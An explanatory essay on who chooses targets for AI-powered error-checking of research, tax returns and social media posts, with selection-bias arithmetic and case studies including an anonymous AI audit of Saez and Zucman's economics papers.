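# Who chooses the targets of automated scrutiny, and how the choice can be turned into a weapon

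## What target selection is and how cheap checking changed it

Target selection means deciding whom or what to check. Any organization that looks for faults has to do it. A tax office picks returns to audit, a prosecutor picks cases, and a journal picks papers for a second look. The problem is old in law and public administration, but it now concerns software too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots, can search a long document for errors for cents or a few dollars.

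Automated scrutiny means checking people, texts, organisations or AI systems for faults when software does most of the checking. The target is the person or thing being checked, and the selector is whoever chooses the target, either directly or by writing a rule.

### The stages of a check

Anyone running a check must first choose a population, the pool from which targets come. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in AI research published by two conferences and one journal. They chose these three partly for their influence and partly for convenience, because all three publish through the same website, in a single-column layout that software reads with few errors. They also left out any file larger than 10 megabytes. Papers published elsewhere, or whose figures pushed the file over that limit, could not appear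 in the results.

In many checks, the next step is a nomination, which is a request, vote, payment or complaint from an outsider who wants a particular target examined. Bianchi and colleagues took no nominations and chose 2,500 papers at random. Public agencies often accept nominations. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a unit that pursues people who don't file tax returns. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some of the unit's cases come from referrals inside and outside the IRS.

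Scope comes next. It defines what the checker may examine in a target and what it must leave alone. Bianchi and colleagues instructed their software to report objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and to ignore novelty, writing quality and experimental design. The software could therefore report no mistakes in a paper with perfect algebra and a worthless experiment.

The choice of tool affects what a check finds, though checking looks like the technical part. When the researchers planted 90 errors in their own papers, the checker found 60 percent of them. Someone also has to rank the targets beforehand or the findings afterwards, since few people have time for all of them. In this study the software marked the mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader. Human reviewers looked at 263 genuine mistakes and called 86 of them substantive. The software had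 chosen 76, and 62 were on both lists. Reasonable judges differ on what counts as serious, so whoever sets the threshold has some discretion.

The last stage is publication or punishment. Bianchi and colleagues published averages and paraphrased their examples without naming the papers. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents retest ten studies from a management journal and referred to the studies as Papers A to J to protect the authors' reputations. By contrast, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers, names two economists in its title.

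### Four rules for choosing targets

Random selection means choosing by lottery, with known chances. A football league uses it when it draws two players by lot after a match for a drug test. The selector has to be able to state the chances, but they need not be equal. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, drew 1,600 papers from one conference and 400 from the journal.

Demand-driven selection means choosing a target because someone asked for it to be checked, as when a health inspector visits a restaurant after a diner complains. Political scientists compare this to a fire alarm, and contrast it with a police patrol that goes around looking for problems.

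In risk-scored selection, a model predicts where faults are and checkers look there first. Banks do this when their software holds back a card payment that resembles earlier frauds.

Full coverage means checking every member of the population, as an airport does when it X-rays every cabin bag.

One agency can use several of these rules together. *Compliance presence*, a chapter of the IRS's yearly data book, mentions random sampling and computerised screening as ways of picking returns for audit. The IRS picks other returns because of referrals, and its computers compare returns with the forms that employers and banks file about the same people.

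The rules give different people influence over who gets picked. Under a lottery, the selector's influence ends once the population and the odds are fixed. Under a complaints system, much of that influence passes to the people who complain. Under a risk score, much of it passes to the people who build the model and pick the past cases it learns from. Under full coverage, nobody seems to choose the targets.

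### Jackson's warning

The best-known account of how selection goes wrong is a speech that Robert H. Jackson, then US Attorney General, gave to the assembled federal prosecutors on 1 April 1940. He later became a Supreme Court justice and a prosecutor at Nuremberg. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) reprints the speech in full.

Jackson said that even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not reach every probable violation of federal law, and that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half the drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to select cases, and Jackson thought they could properly do so by how flagrant the offence is, how much it harms the public, and how certain the proof is. But he worried that a person who may choose cases may also choose defendants. There are so many offences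 in law that a prosecutor has a fair chance of pinning at least a technical violation on almost anyone. A prosecutor abuses this power by "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with, or by sending out investigators to find it. Jackson expected the victims to be people with the wrong political views, members of unpopular groups, and anyone who stood in the prosecutor's way.

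Selective enforcement, the broader term, means applying a general rule to some violators and not to others in the same position. Some of it is unavoidable, since an officer who stops one speeding car lets others go by. It becomes abuse when the reason for the choice is bad. Such abuse is hard to contest because the accusation may well be true, as when an officer stops a speeding driver out of spite. To show what was wrong with the stop, the driver needs to know about the speeding cars the officer let go, and one defendant rarely has that information.

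Jackson offered few rules against this danger. He noted that federal prosecutors need Senate confirmation, but otherwise relied on their character and a sense of fair play that he thought impossible to define. The argument continues among American lawyers. The Jackson List points to a recent essay by Hagan Scotten, a former federal prosecutor, who holds that the speech, where people follow it, does more good than the Justice Department's written rules. Whatever its merits for appointed officials, an appeal to character gives little protection against a program that anyone can download and use to scrutinize anyone else.

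Jackson's point about crowded law books also applies to published research. The software flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 (99.2 percent) of the 2,500 papers that Bianchi and colleagues sampled at random. Most of the mistakes were minor, and human experts who reviewed 316 of the flags rejected about one in six. Still, a critic who picks an author first and then looks for errors can be almost certain of finding something to report.

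### What a check used to cost, and what it costs now

For a long time, the price of expert labour made such a search too expensive for most people. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes a system for testing whether social science results can be reproduced, reports that before automation it took 347 researchers to reproduce 110 papers, and that a project to repeat 100 psychology studies ran for over five years. Few people with a grudge could organise that much work. The expense gave less protection against governments and large companies, which could always pay for investigators, and Jackson was speaking to people who had a staff.

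By 2025 a simple check of a paper cost very little. heise online's *No more calculation errors?*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, put the cost at between 15 cents and several dollars a paper for the Black Spatula Project, a group that tests language models as error-finders, with a false-alarm rate of around ten percent. Bianchi and colleagues paid less than 50 cents a paper. At that rate, checking a career's worth of 140 articles costs under $70. Users don't need to build their own tool either. University of Chicago's *UChicago Researchers Build a Tool to Help Fix Peer Review* describes an open-source reviewer that any researcher can run for less than the price of a cup of coffee.

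These cheap checks are much like careful proofreading. By 2026, agents (language models that write and run programs over many steps with little supervision) could also redo the work behind a paper. An earlier study had asked 164 teams of finance researchers to test six hypotheses on the same market data, to see how far their answers would differ, and it took roughly 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao ran a similar exercise with 150 agents in about 25 hours for $1,558. The agents tried a narrower range of methods than the human teams had, so the comparison is not exact. For the ten management studies, agents listed the defensible ways of analysing each dataset, threw out the invalid ones, and ran the rest to see whether the published conclusion held. This took hours and cost tens of dollars per paper.

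Checking also grew in scale as it became cheaper. Earlier large studies of reproducibility in economics covered dozens or hundreds of articles. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) covered all 4,452 available replication packages (the data and code that authors deposit with a journal) from five leading journals since 2000. The software reran the calculations and flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 articles or their appendices. It also tested how fragile the results were and found that removing a single unit from the data changed a reported estimate by more than 100 percent in 963 of 1,908 articles. A discrepancy need not overturn an article's conclusion, but it is a fault that someone could publicise.

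Accuracy has improved quickly too, at least on test problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured recall, the share of known errors that a checker finds, on papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30 percent, and about eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99 percent on papers with one known error each. Over the preceding year, the lowest cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90. But recall falls when a paper contains several errors, and the models' stated confidence is too unreliable for users to decide when to skip human review. People still have to sort the output, and the cost of their time has not fallen as much.

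Automated checking takes so little effort that almost anyone can search one person's work for a fault, which makes Jackson's problem worse. But it also eases the problem by weakening the old excuse that nobody can check everyone.

### Why full coverage still leaves a choice

An airport X-rays every bag, and then an officer decides which ones to open. The IRS checks tax returns in a similar way. Its Automated Underreporter Program compares individual returns with what employers, banks and brokers have reported about the same people. The agency received about 2.1 billion of those reports for tax year 2013. TIGTA's *Automated Underreporter Program Tax Assessments Have Increased Significantly* (2015), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the matching routinely identified discrepancies in more than 20 million returns a year. The program had the staff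 to review about five million. TIGTA (2017) reported that a separate comparison of the wages and withholding that employers report on different forms produced 137,272 discrepancies for tax year 2013, and that the IRS worked 17 percent of them.

So the selection happens after the check, among the findings. The IRS does this with filters, which it tuned for yield. Between fiscal years 2004 and 2013, the share of selected cases that led to contact with the taxpayer rose from 66 to 86 percent. That aim is sensible for an agency short of staff, but a different one, such as giving every discrepancy an equal chance of review, would have sent the letters to different people. Budgets also affect who is contacted. Examiners closed 4.89 million of these cases in fiscal 2013, and the IRS data book lists 987,460 for fiscal 2025. The two counts come from different publications and may not be exactly comparable,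 but a taxpayer with the same discrepancy was probably much less likely to hear about it in the later year.

Automated checking also still has a limited scope. GAO found that the program used 27 of the 50 kinds of third-party form it had identified, and that the IRS entered only limited data from paper forms on partnership income into its systems. A taxpayer who leaves out wages is therefore more likely to cause a mismatch than one who leaves out a share of a partnership's profits, even though the computers go through both returns.

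Discretion also affects penalties. The program's software charged a negligence penalty only when a taxpayer repeated the same kind of omission within four years. The inspector general wanted the penalty to apply to the first omission so that taxpayers would be treated consistently, but the IRS refused. Either rule could be fair if examiners applied it to everyone. However, the same audit found that examiners had waived other required penalties, at a cost of about $3.25 million.

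Research is acquiring a similar surplus of findings. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) cites an exercise in which *The Economist* and the verification firm Refine randomly selected 100 papers recently accepted by the top five economics journals. AI models flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, and a human reviewed the serious errors. One paper in ten contained a grave error. Many of the other problems were matters of interpretation or mismatches between the text and a table, which readers would be unlikely to hear about unless somebody chose to raise them.

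A store of findings like this can make Jackson's danger worse. His prosecutor had to send out investigators after picking the man, while someone who already holds the results for everybody only needs to look up the name, so it matters who holds them. Kaurov and Oreskes (2025), in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expected an audit of the whole scholarly record before long, possibly by a government watchdog, a think tank, an anti-science group or a company that wants to damage public trust in science. They advised scientists to carry it out first.

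## How the choice of target can decide the finding

If almost any target will yield a fault, whoever picks the target largely decides the result in advance. A short calculation shows that this can happen even when faults are not very common.

### The chance of at least one flag

Suppose a paper contains k claims that a checker can test, and the checker flags each one with probability q. Each claim then passes with probability 1 − q. If the claims are independent of one another, all k of them pass with probability (1 − q)^k, which gives

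P(at least one flag) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

At a flag rate of 2 percent, a paper with 60 claims has about a 70 percent chance of at least one flag, since 0.98^60 is about 0.30. Sixty claims is not many for a paper with several tables. The chance is about 18 percent for a paper with 10 claims and 98 percent for one with 200.

If a critic runs this checker over 40 papers by one author and none by a rival who makes mistakes at the same rate, the critic will get an average of 48 flags, spread over 28 papers. The rival will get none because nobody checked the rival's papers. The chance that all 40 of the first author's papers pass is less than one in a billion billion. For that author to have even odds of getting no flags across the 2,400 claims in those papers, the flag rate would have to fall to about one in 3,500.

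The same arithmetic can mislead researchers who have no target in mind. Kusumegi and colleagues studied whether scientists post more papers once they start using language models. They dated each scientist's first use to the first month in which a detector flagged any of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, pointed out that a month with more papers gives the detector more chances to flag one. The supposed date of adoption therefore tends to fall in a productive month, whether or not the scientist changed anything.

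Checking whether a paper has at least one flag is also a poor way to tell careful authors from careless ones. An author whose claims are flagged at a rate of 3.8 percent, nearly twice the ordinary rate, has a 90 percent chance of a flag on a 60-claim paper, against 70 percent for the ordinary author. If one author in ten is that careless, a flag on a single paper raises the probability that its author is careless only to about one in eight. Forty papers are more informative, since the careless author would have about 36 flagged and the ordinary one about 28, but only readers who know that 28 is ordinary can use the count.

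The formula assumes that each claim is flagged independently of the others. Real errors cluster, because a mistake in one data file can spoil every figure that depends on it. If the 60 claims come in ten groups of six, and the claims in each group are either all flagged or all passed, the chance of a flag on one paper drops from 70 to 18 percent. The average number of flags stays the same, but they are concentrated in fewer papers. A critic with 40 such papers to search would still expect to find about seven with flags, and would almost always find at least one. Errors can also recur across papers. An economist who uses the same data series for twenty years may repeat one disputed assumption in dozens of articles, and a checker that counts every appearance will report one disagreement as dozens of problems.

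A flag isn't always a fault, either. If e is the share of claims that are wrong, r the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, and f the share of sound claims that it flags anyway, then

q = e·r + (1 − e)·f

If 1 percent of claims are wrong, and a checker flags 90 percent of those and 1.1 percent of the sound ones, it flags about 2 percent of all claims, and more than half of its flags are false. It would still flag at least one claim in 48 percent of error-free papers, so an author of 40 such papers would see about 19 of them flagged.

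The real proportion of false alarms depends on the tool. The *Economist* article that Cowen quotes described an experiment in which Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Mistakes by the AI and by the humans accounted for roughly equal shares of the discrepancies. With better models, human mistakes accounted for a larger share.

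The threshold for a fault matters as much as the tool. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reported the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 papers from before August 2026 on arXiv, a site where mathematicians post work before review. The search found no counterexample in 36 percent of the papers. In 28 percent the wording left a gap although the intention was clear, 30 percent had an error with a simple repair, and 6 percent had a central claim that needed reworking. A critic of any of these mathematicians could choose a base rate (the share of ordinary papers in which the same check finds a fault) of 64 percent or 6 percent, depending on what the critic wanted to call an error.

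The base rate also changes over time. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, 61 percent yielded no counterexample and only two had a major error. Many colleagues told Gehrunger that they now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the improvement. If so, an author's old papers will look worse than anyone's new ones.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, are known for measuring inequality and arguing for higher taxes on the rich. On 28 October 2026, six days before the American midterm elections, Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, linked to an AI audit of their work titled *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work. Kelkar (2026), writing in *The future of replications and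 peer review in the age of AI* on 16 November, still could not identify the author. Nobody has shown that the author timed the audit for the election, and the author's anonymity makes this hard to determine.

According to *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, two AI agents examined every paper separately, one running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each collected the paper, its appendices and its data, and recalculated the main numbers from the authors' own files. Where possible, the agents also went back to original sources such as tax statistics and national accounts. They examined the assumptions and checked whether cited works supported the claims attached to them. A third agent, the adjudicator, then tried to refute every reported problem, discarded those it refuted, and looked for problems that both of the first two agents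 had missed. It graded a problem as major if it materially changed a core number, moderate if it affected secondary results or modestly changed a core number, and minor if it was a slip in arithmetic or presentation.

The agents reported 2,035 problems in 138 papers, or about 15 per paper, and considered 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. According to the site, 69 percent of papers "have at least one", but it doesn't specify one of what. This almost certainly means a serious problem, though EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) took it to mean a problem of any kind. The newest papers on the list have between 11 and 22 problems each, so it would be strange if nearly a third of the papers had none. Also, if 147 problems fell at random on 138 papers, about 66 percent of the papers would get at least one, which is close to the site's figure.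 The 69 percent therefore adds very little to the count of 147.

Some of the findings are definite and anyone can check them. In July 2026 Ben Tippet and Zucman estimated that a 2 percent minimum tax on British households worth over £100 million would raise £10.41 billion. The tax would charge only the gap between 2 percent of a household's wealth and the income tax it already pays, so the estimate depends on how much these households pay now. Tippet and Zucman assumed 0.2 percent of wealth for all of them. The auditors objected that the study Tippet and Zucman relied on had assumed 1.2 percent for households worth between £100 million and £1 billion. With that study's figures, the estimate falls to £8.01 billion. The auditors also objected that another paper, on offshore wealth, included no test of whether a change after 2013 was larger than chance alone could produce.

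Other entries are disagreements or limitations. Saez and Zucman assign the whole corporate tax to shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. Under the agencies' assumption, the tax rate of the top 1 percent has fallen by 8 to 10 points since 1950 instead of 13. Economists have argued for decades about who bears this tax, and the audited paper is about how to do such an analysis. The auditors also listed as a moderate problem that a paper on Swedish holding companies had data only from 2000 onwards. The total of 2,035 doesn't show how many entries are of this kind.

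Among major and moderate problems with a clear direction, the site counts 703 (97 percent) that made a paper's claim look stronger than it should and 19 that made it look weaker. Such a split would be practically impossible if errors were equally likely to fall either way, so a reader may naturally suspect that the authors distorted their results.

An even split is the wrong thing to expect, though, because errors that help the main claim probably survive more often in anybody's papers. Researchers tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, and journals prefer to publish striking results. The grading also pushed up the 97 percent figure. The adjudicator graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim, so a mistake whose correction would strengthen the claim would tend to be graded as minor, and the figure leaves out minor problems.

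This is why the 97 percent needs a comparison group of similar papers that the same agents check in the same way. The obvious candidates are papers by Gerald Auten and David Splinter, economists who find a much smaller rise in American inequality. If the agents found that 95 percent of the errors in those papers favoured Auten and Splinter's claims, the 97 percent would reflect economics or the agents' instructions more than anything particular to Saez and Zucman. If the figure for Auten and Splinter were 55 percent, the gap would be strong evidence of a slant in Saez and Zucman's work.

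The audit's headline figures and its account of the method include no such group. Kelkar reported that the author shared no data or code from the audit, although the site lists the problems paper by paper. EconoTimes noted that the site cited no independent review of the findings as a whole. Outsiders can therefore check individual entries against the papers, but they can't rerun the audit or run it on somebody else's papers to get a base rate.

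### What similar checks find in other economics papers

Two other checks of economics papers, neither of which started with a named target, came out within a few weeks of this one. Schwartz and colleagues reran replication packages, and *The Economist* and Refine examined a random sample of papers.

| Check | Papers | Rule for choosing | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of Saez and Zucman | 138 | Work by two economists | Problems, including disputed assumptions | About 15 per paper; 69% with a serious one |
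| Schwartz and colleagues | 4,452 | Every available package from five journals | Mismatches between rerun and published results | 78% with at least one |
| *The Economist* and Refine, as quoted by Cowen | 100 | Random sample of recently accepted papers | Issues of any kind, with human review of serious errors | About 42 per paper; 10% with a grave one |

The three checks in this table counted different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Saez and Zucman are unusually careful or unusually careless. A partisan could still call them careful because Refine's check raised nearly three times as many issues per paper as the audit of their work did, or careless because their papers were seven times as likely to have a serious error.

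A discrepancy counted by Schwartz and colleagues may lie in an appendix, where they describe their computing as less complete. They also use the reproduction step to test whether the software has understood the original code, so the software may have caused some of the mismatches. They state that they do not aim to evaluate articles. In *Trust in data*, the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop (2026) points out that an analysis can reproduce perfectly and still reach an unjustified conclusion if the data are flawed or the method doesn't suit the question. A count of discrepancies therefore includes harmless mismatches and misses some of the worst errors.

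Refine and the anonymous auditor used similar labels, "grave" and "serious", but different reviewers applied them. At Refine a human checked the serious errors and probably rejected some flags, while in the audit of Saez and Zucman an AI agent did the grading. The papers in Refine's sample had all passed peer review at top journals in 2026, when authors could already check their drafts with AI, whereas the Saez and Zucman list includes older work and working papers that no journal had reviewed. Because Refine's sample had only 100 papers, 10 of them bad, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 17 percent. *The Economist* similarly warned about comparing this sample with an AI check of 1,000 papers written by AI, of which 842 contained a severe error.

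Comparing articles within one check would be fairer than comparing results from different checks. Saez and Zucman have published in several of the five journals that Schwartz and colleagues covered, so that collection probably includes some of their articles. Their discrepancy rate and everyone else's would at least be measured with the same software and the same definition of a discrepancy.

Cowen had seen the 78 percent figure before he posted the audit. On 1 October, in *Merging LLMs and economics research*, Cowen (2026) quoted the abstract, which reported 3,460 discrepancies, and added a short remark about papers fading into the background. He was right not to call for a revaluation of the five journals, since a discrepancy may be trivial. Four weeks later he called for a "radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's work, in a post that did not mention the 78 percent figure.

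### The astrophysics audit

Selection can mislead even when it isn't aimed at a named opponent. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced on the social network X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He said that the index held about 150,000 papers and that 50,000 had been audited. The computer scientist Greg Durrett, who works with astronomers, read the details and explained in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) that the software had screened those 50,000 papers only for shallow signs of trouble, such as copied text, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and had found very little. The 872 errors came from a deeper check of 659 papers, which began with the 200 most cited and added 459 in a later pass.

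Dividing the 872 errors by 50,000 papers gives fewer than two errors per hundred papers, which makes the field look healthy, while dividing them by 659 gives about 132 per hundred, which makes it look rotten. The second denominator is the right one for the deep check, but those 659 papers were chosen because they are highly cited, so they are not a representative sample of astrophysics. Highly cited papers may be better than average, or they may be longer and bolder and so offer more claims to flag. It is still sensible to check them first, since many later papers build on them, but their error rate can't be used to estimate how often astrophysicists make mistakes.

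Many of the errors may also be false alarms. Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few entries about papers he knew. The first concerned simulations of how a galaxy's share of heavy elements relates to its mass. According to the AI, the simulations agreed with observations only because the paper mixed calibrations, the formulas that turn observed light into amounts of heavy elements. Torrey thought the claim of agreement was perhaps generous, but supported by the evidence and not an error. He said the AI's correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. He had no obvious reason to protect the paper, since he is an author of other work that criticises its claim.

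Durrett concluded that many of the 872 were the AI's errors, and that experts were now spending their time fixing them. This is good evidence that the headline number is too high, but it doesn't show by how much. Torrey looked at only a few entries, which he chose because he knew the papers, so the rebuttal also has a selection problem, though a smaller one than the audit's. Experts could estimate the share of false alarms in the whole list by reviewing 50 entries drawn at random.

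### Is it fair to audit one side?

If Tippet and Zucman's estimate is £2.4 billion too high, a finance minister considering the tax needs to know, whatever the auditor's politics. A hostile reader may be the best person to find such a mistake, since friends and collaborators have less reason to look. Zucman has done this kind of checking himself. In a 2024 thread, which the blog himaginary (2024) reposted, he described going painstakingly through Auten and Splinter's code and assumptions. He reported empirical errors, conceptual errors and questionable assumptions, and concluded that with corrections their method gave the same rise in inequality as his own. He too had picked opponents and searched their work, but he did it under his own name and in a paper they could answer.

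It also makes sense to check influential work more than the rest, because the harm from an error depends on how many people act on it. A mistake in a paper that shapes tax policy can do far more harm than one in a paper that nobody reads. Cowen's call for a revaluation covered the policy arguments as well as the research. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is hopeful about cheap checking in general. Kelkar reports that Pielke expects a "replication revolution" because checking published work now takes far less time and money, and that he has used AI to update his own 1999 paper. But Pielke also holds that people who replicate others' work must open their own to the same scrutiny. He thought people could ignore this audit because its anonymous author had not done so.

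Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. He also called Cowen a merchant of doubt, a term for people who denied the harms of smoking, and brought up his connection to the investor Peter Thiel. None of that bears on whether the British estimate is right. His more serious answer was that researchers around the world had scrutinised the work for years, with public code and data. That record should count in the work's favour, but peer review at the best journals still let through a grave error in one of every ten papers that Refine sampled. Peer review is also no evidence for the British estimate, since EconoTimes reports that the paper's cover describes it as a discussion document that has not been peer reviewed.

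The audit was possible because the agents could work from the authors' own public files. An author who publishes code and data gives a checker many more claims to test, and in the formula above a larger k means more flags. If critics count flags without considering how much each author disclosed, they give authors a reason to withhold their code and data.

Kelkar, a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, objects mainly to the adversarial use of these tools. He thinks AI review could be great for science where people use it cooperatively, and the mathematicians who check drafts before posting them give that hope some support. Where people use it adversarially, he expects so many papers and replications, without end, that everything gets lost. He also holds that nobody gained anything from this quarrel. That is too harsh, since a specific and checkable objection to a tax estimate is a gain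 if it holds up.

Much of the dispute comes from treating two conclusions as one. Showing that an estimate is £2.4 billion too high doesn't require a comparison group, but showing that its authors are less reliable than others does. So does deciding whether to believe Saez and Zucman or Auten and Splinter, because that depends on the errors on both sides. An audit of one side can only lower confidence in that side, even if the other would have done worse. In his post, Cowen moves from the first conclusion to the second. He wrote that AI would bring gains and losses in status, and that he saw this as a case of loss. But status is relative, so if most economists' papers would fare as badly, there is no reason to rank Saez and Zucman below their colleagues.

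Gao and Xiao's agents reanalysed management studies for tens of dollars per study. At that price, the missing comparison, an audit of 138 papers by other economists in the same field, would cost a few thousand dollars.

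## Voters, payers and users who direct automated checkers

The anonymous auditor of Saez and Zucman seems to have chosen targets without outside input. Other checkers leave part of the choice to outsiders, who vote, pay, press a button or type a question. Even if the software treats every target alike, the results may be lopsided because the outsiders helped choose the targets for their own reasons.

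### Token holders and YesNoError

YesNoError uses language models to search scientific papers for mistakes, and funds the work with its own cryptocurrency. According to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025), the software analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months, and its founder, AI entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, wanted to check all scientific papers. YesNoError planned to let holders of the currency decide which papers the software examined first.

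Whoever orders the queue decides which papers get checked at all, unless someone pays to check every paper much faster. YesNoError puts the world's total at more than 90 million papers, which would take about 400 years to check at the pace of those two months. Checking them all would cost about $27 million at the project's average price of 30 cents a paper.

In a token vote, influence usually grows with the number of tokens a person owns. Someone who dislikes a field can buy tokens, vote for its papers to be checked and wait for flags. Targeting a single paper would usually produce no flag, since YesNoError's dashboard lists problems in only 1,333 of 40,318 papers, or 3.3 percent. At that rate, checking a thousand papers from one field would flag about 33. Most of the flagged papers on the dashboard had problems with the writing, such as a misspelt drug name, and only 180 had a problem with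 the mathematics. An attacker could still publicise the 33 papers as faulty without saying what kinds of problems they had.

Critics were particularly worried about politically contested science. Opponents of climate policy, for example, could point the software at climate research, leave neighbouring fields unexamined, and present the flags as the findings of a neutral machine. The anti-science group that Kaurov and Oreskes worried about would only need to buy tokens to do this. Academica's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers* reports that researchers also worry more generally about false positives and damaged reputations. Nature noted that many of the flags on YesNoError's website had not yet been verified by a human.

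It is unclear how much of the voting plan was carried out. CoinMarketCap's *What is yesnoerror (YNE)?* (2025), a machine-written profile, describes token holders voting on priority areas such as cancer research or AI ethics. Voting on areas makes it harder to single out one author, but voters could still single out a whole field, such as climate science. The dashboard shows costs, sources and flags, but no votes. Four of the first five papers on its list concern GLP-1, the hormone that weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic imitate, and all four entered the list on 12 February 2025, so somebody may have been choosing by topic. There may be an innocent reason, but the list doesn't show who wanted those papers checked.

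### Paid reviewers and willing authors

ERROR, a project co-founded by the psychologist Malte Elson of the University of Bern, also uses money to direct scrutiny. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains that it pays human reviewers to check highly cited papers for errors, as software companies pay outsiders to find bugs. The paper's authors must agree first, and they also receive a small fee. ERROR (2025) pays bonuses to both sides even when the reviewer finds only minor errors, so an author loses less by cooperating.

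The first completed review shows how personal the choice of target can be. Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, had gone to college with Elson, and the two discussed which of Wessel's papers to review. Wessel wanted one he had written alone, partly so that no former student without a permanent job would share the blame. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, rechecked a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature review and reported a few slips that didn't affect the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all of the studies, help that a hostile auditor would not have had, and they found more slips.

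ERROR aims to estimate how common errors are in science, but because it requires consent, authors who suspect that their paper is unsound can decline to take part. Its error rate will therefore probably be too low, while a rate from papers nominated by enemies might well be too high. ERROR is also slow. When The Transmitter interviewed the two men, the project had finished one review and had 12 under way.

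### Readers who request notes on X

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm publishes a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Since July 2024, ordinary X users have been able to ask for a note on a post through *Request a Community Note*. They need a verified phone number and can make up to five requests a day at first. That limit can rise if their requests lead to helpful notes, and fall if other people think the posts didn't need one. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the time of the study, X showed an alert to its "top writers", volunteers with a record of helpful notes, once a post had at least five requests. They could respond to the alert or ignore it.

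By May 2025 about 1.7 million users had made 5.9 million requests concerning 2.4 million posts. Only 6.3 percent of those posts reached the threshold of five requests. A small group could organise that many, but a post that annoys only one or two people doesn't get an alert, so the threshold favours scrutiny of people with large audiences. In the researchers' English-language sample of posts over the threshold, the median author had about 327,000 followers.

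The writers were volunteers and chose which requests to act on. About 54 percent of the 98,685 posts in the sample received at least one note, but Chuai and colleagues estimate that requests prompted a top writer's note on only 12 percent. Political posts made up 37 percent of the sample, and their odds of getting a note were 29 percent lower than those of other posts. Writers favoured posts that GPT-4.1 rated as more misleading.

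AI note writers, which are accounts run by outside developers, work under a tighter rule, and their notes go to the same human raters. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reported at the launch in 2025 that they could write only about posts for which users had requested a note. X later gave the best performers access to a larger set of posts, then expanded that set again. According to X's developer documentation, the software retrieves a list of posts that are "eligible to receive a Community Note". Developers choose from this list, so the choice of targets now depends on X's rules for filling it as well as on users' requests.

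R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4 percent of all notes and 13.9 percent of those that X displayed, so raters evidently liked much of their work. The AI writers classified the post as misleading in all 31,464 of their notes, because the interface gives them no way to submit a note saying that a post is accurate. Raters' most common reason for rejecting an AI note, given in about half of the unfavourable ratings, was that the post didn't need one, as when the note corrected a joke.

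Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (February 2026) described a feature in which an AI drafts a note when a top writer requests one, and others then improve it. X has since extended the feature to more contributors. A single request from anyone with access is enough to start a check.

### Users who ask Grok

Any user of X can also tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and ask whether it is true. One request is enough, and a public answer usually appears within seconds, though at busy times Grok now replies only to paying subscribers. Some people may have switched from requesting notes to asking Grok. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* cites an estimate by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that both requests for notes and the number of notes written fell in the three months after Grok arrived.

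Most people who use Grok don't seem to be running campaigns. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, had a language model classify 169,137 prompts from the spring of 2025. It classified 17.8 percent of the prompts as requests for verification and 0.4 percent as harassment, and 77 percent of users tagged Grok only once. The harassment figure probably undercounts attempts to use Grok against someone, because it covers insults and requests for mocking pictures, but a person who wrote "is this true?" under every post by a rival would count as seeking verification. But any single request does limited damage, since Grok's replies typically reach small audiences.

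*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), the newest study, examined how often the doubted posts were false. Wack and Warren drew a 10 percent random sample of fact-check requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and looked up each post in the Community Notes records. Grok rated 19,042 posts as true or false, and it rated 51.4 percent of them true. Excluding requests that seemed rhetorical raised the share to 53.2 percent.

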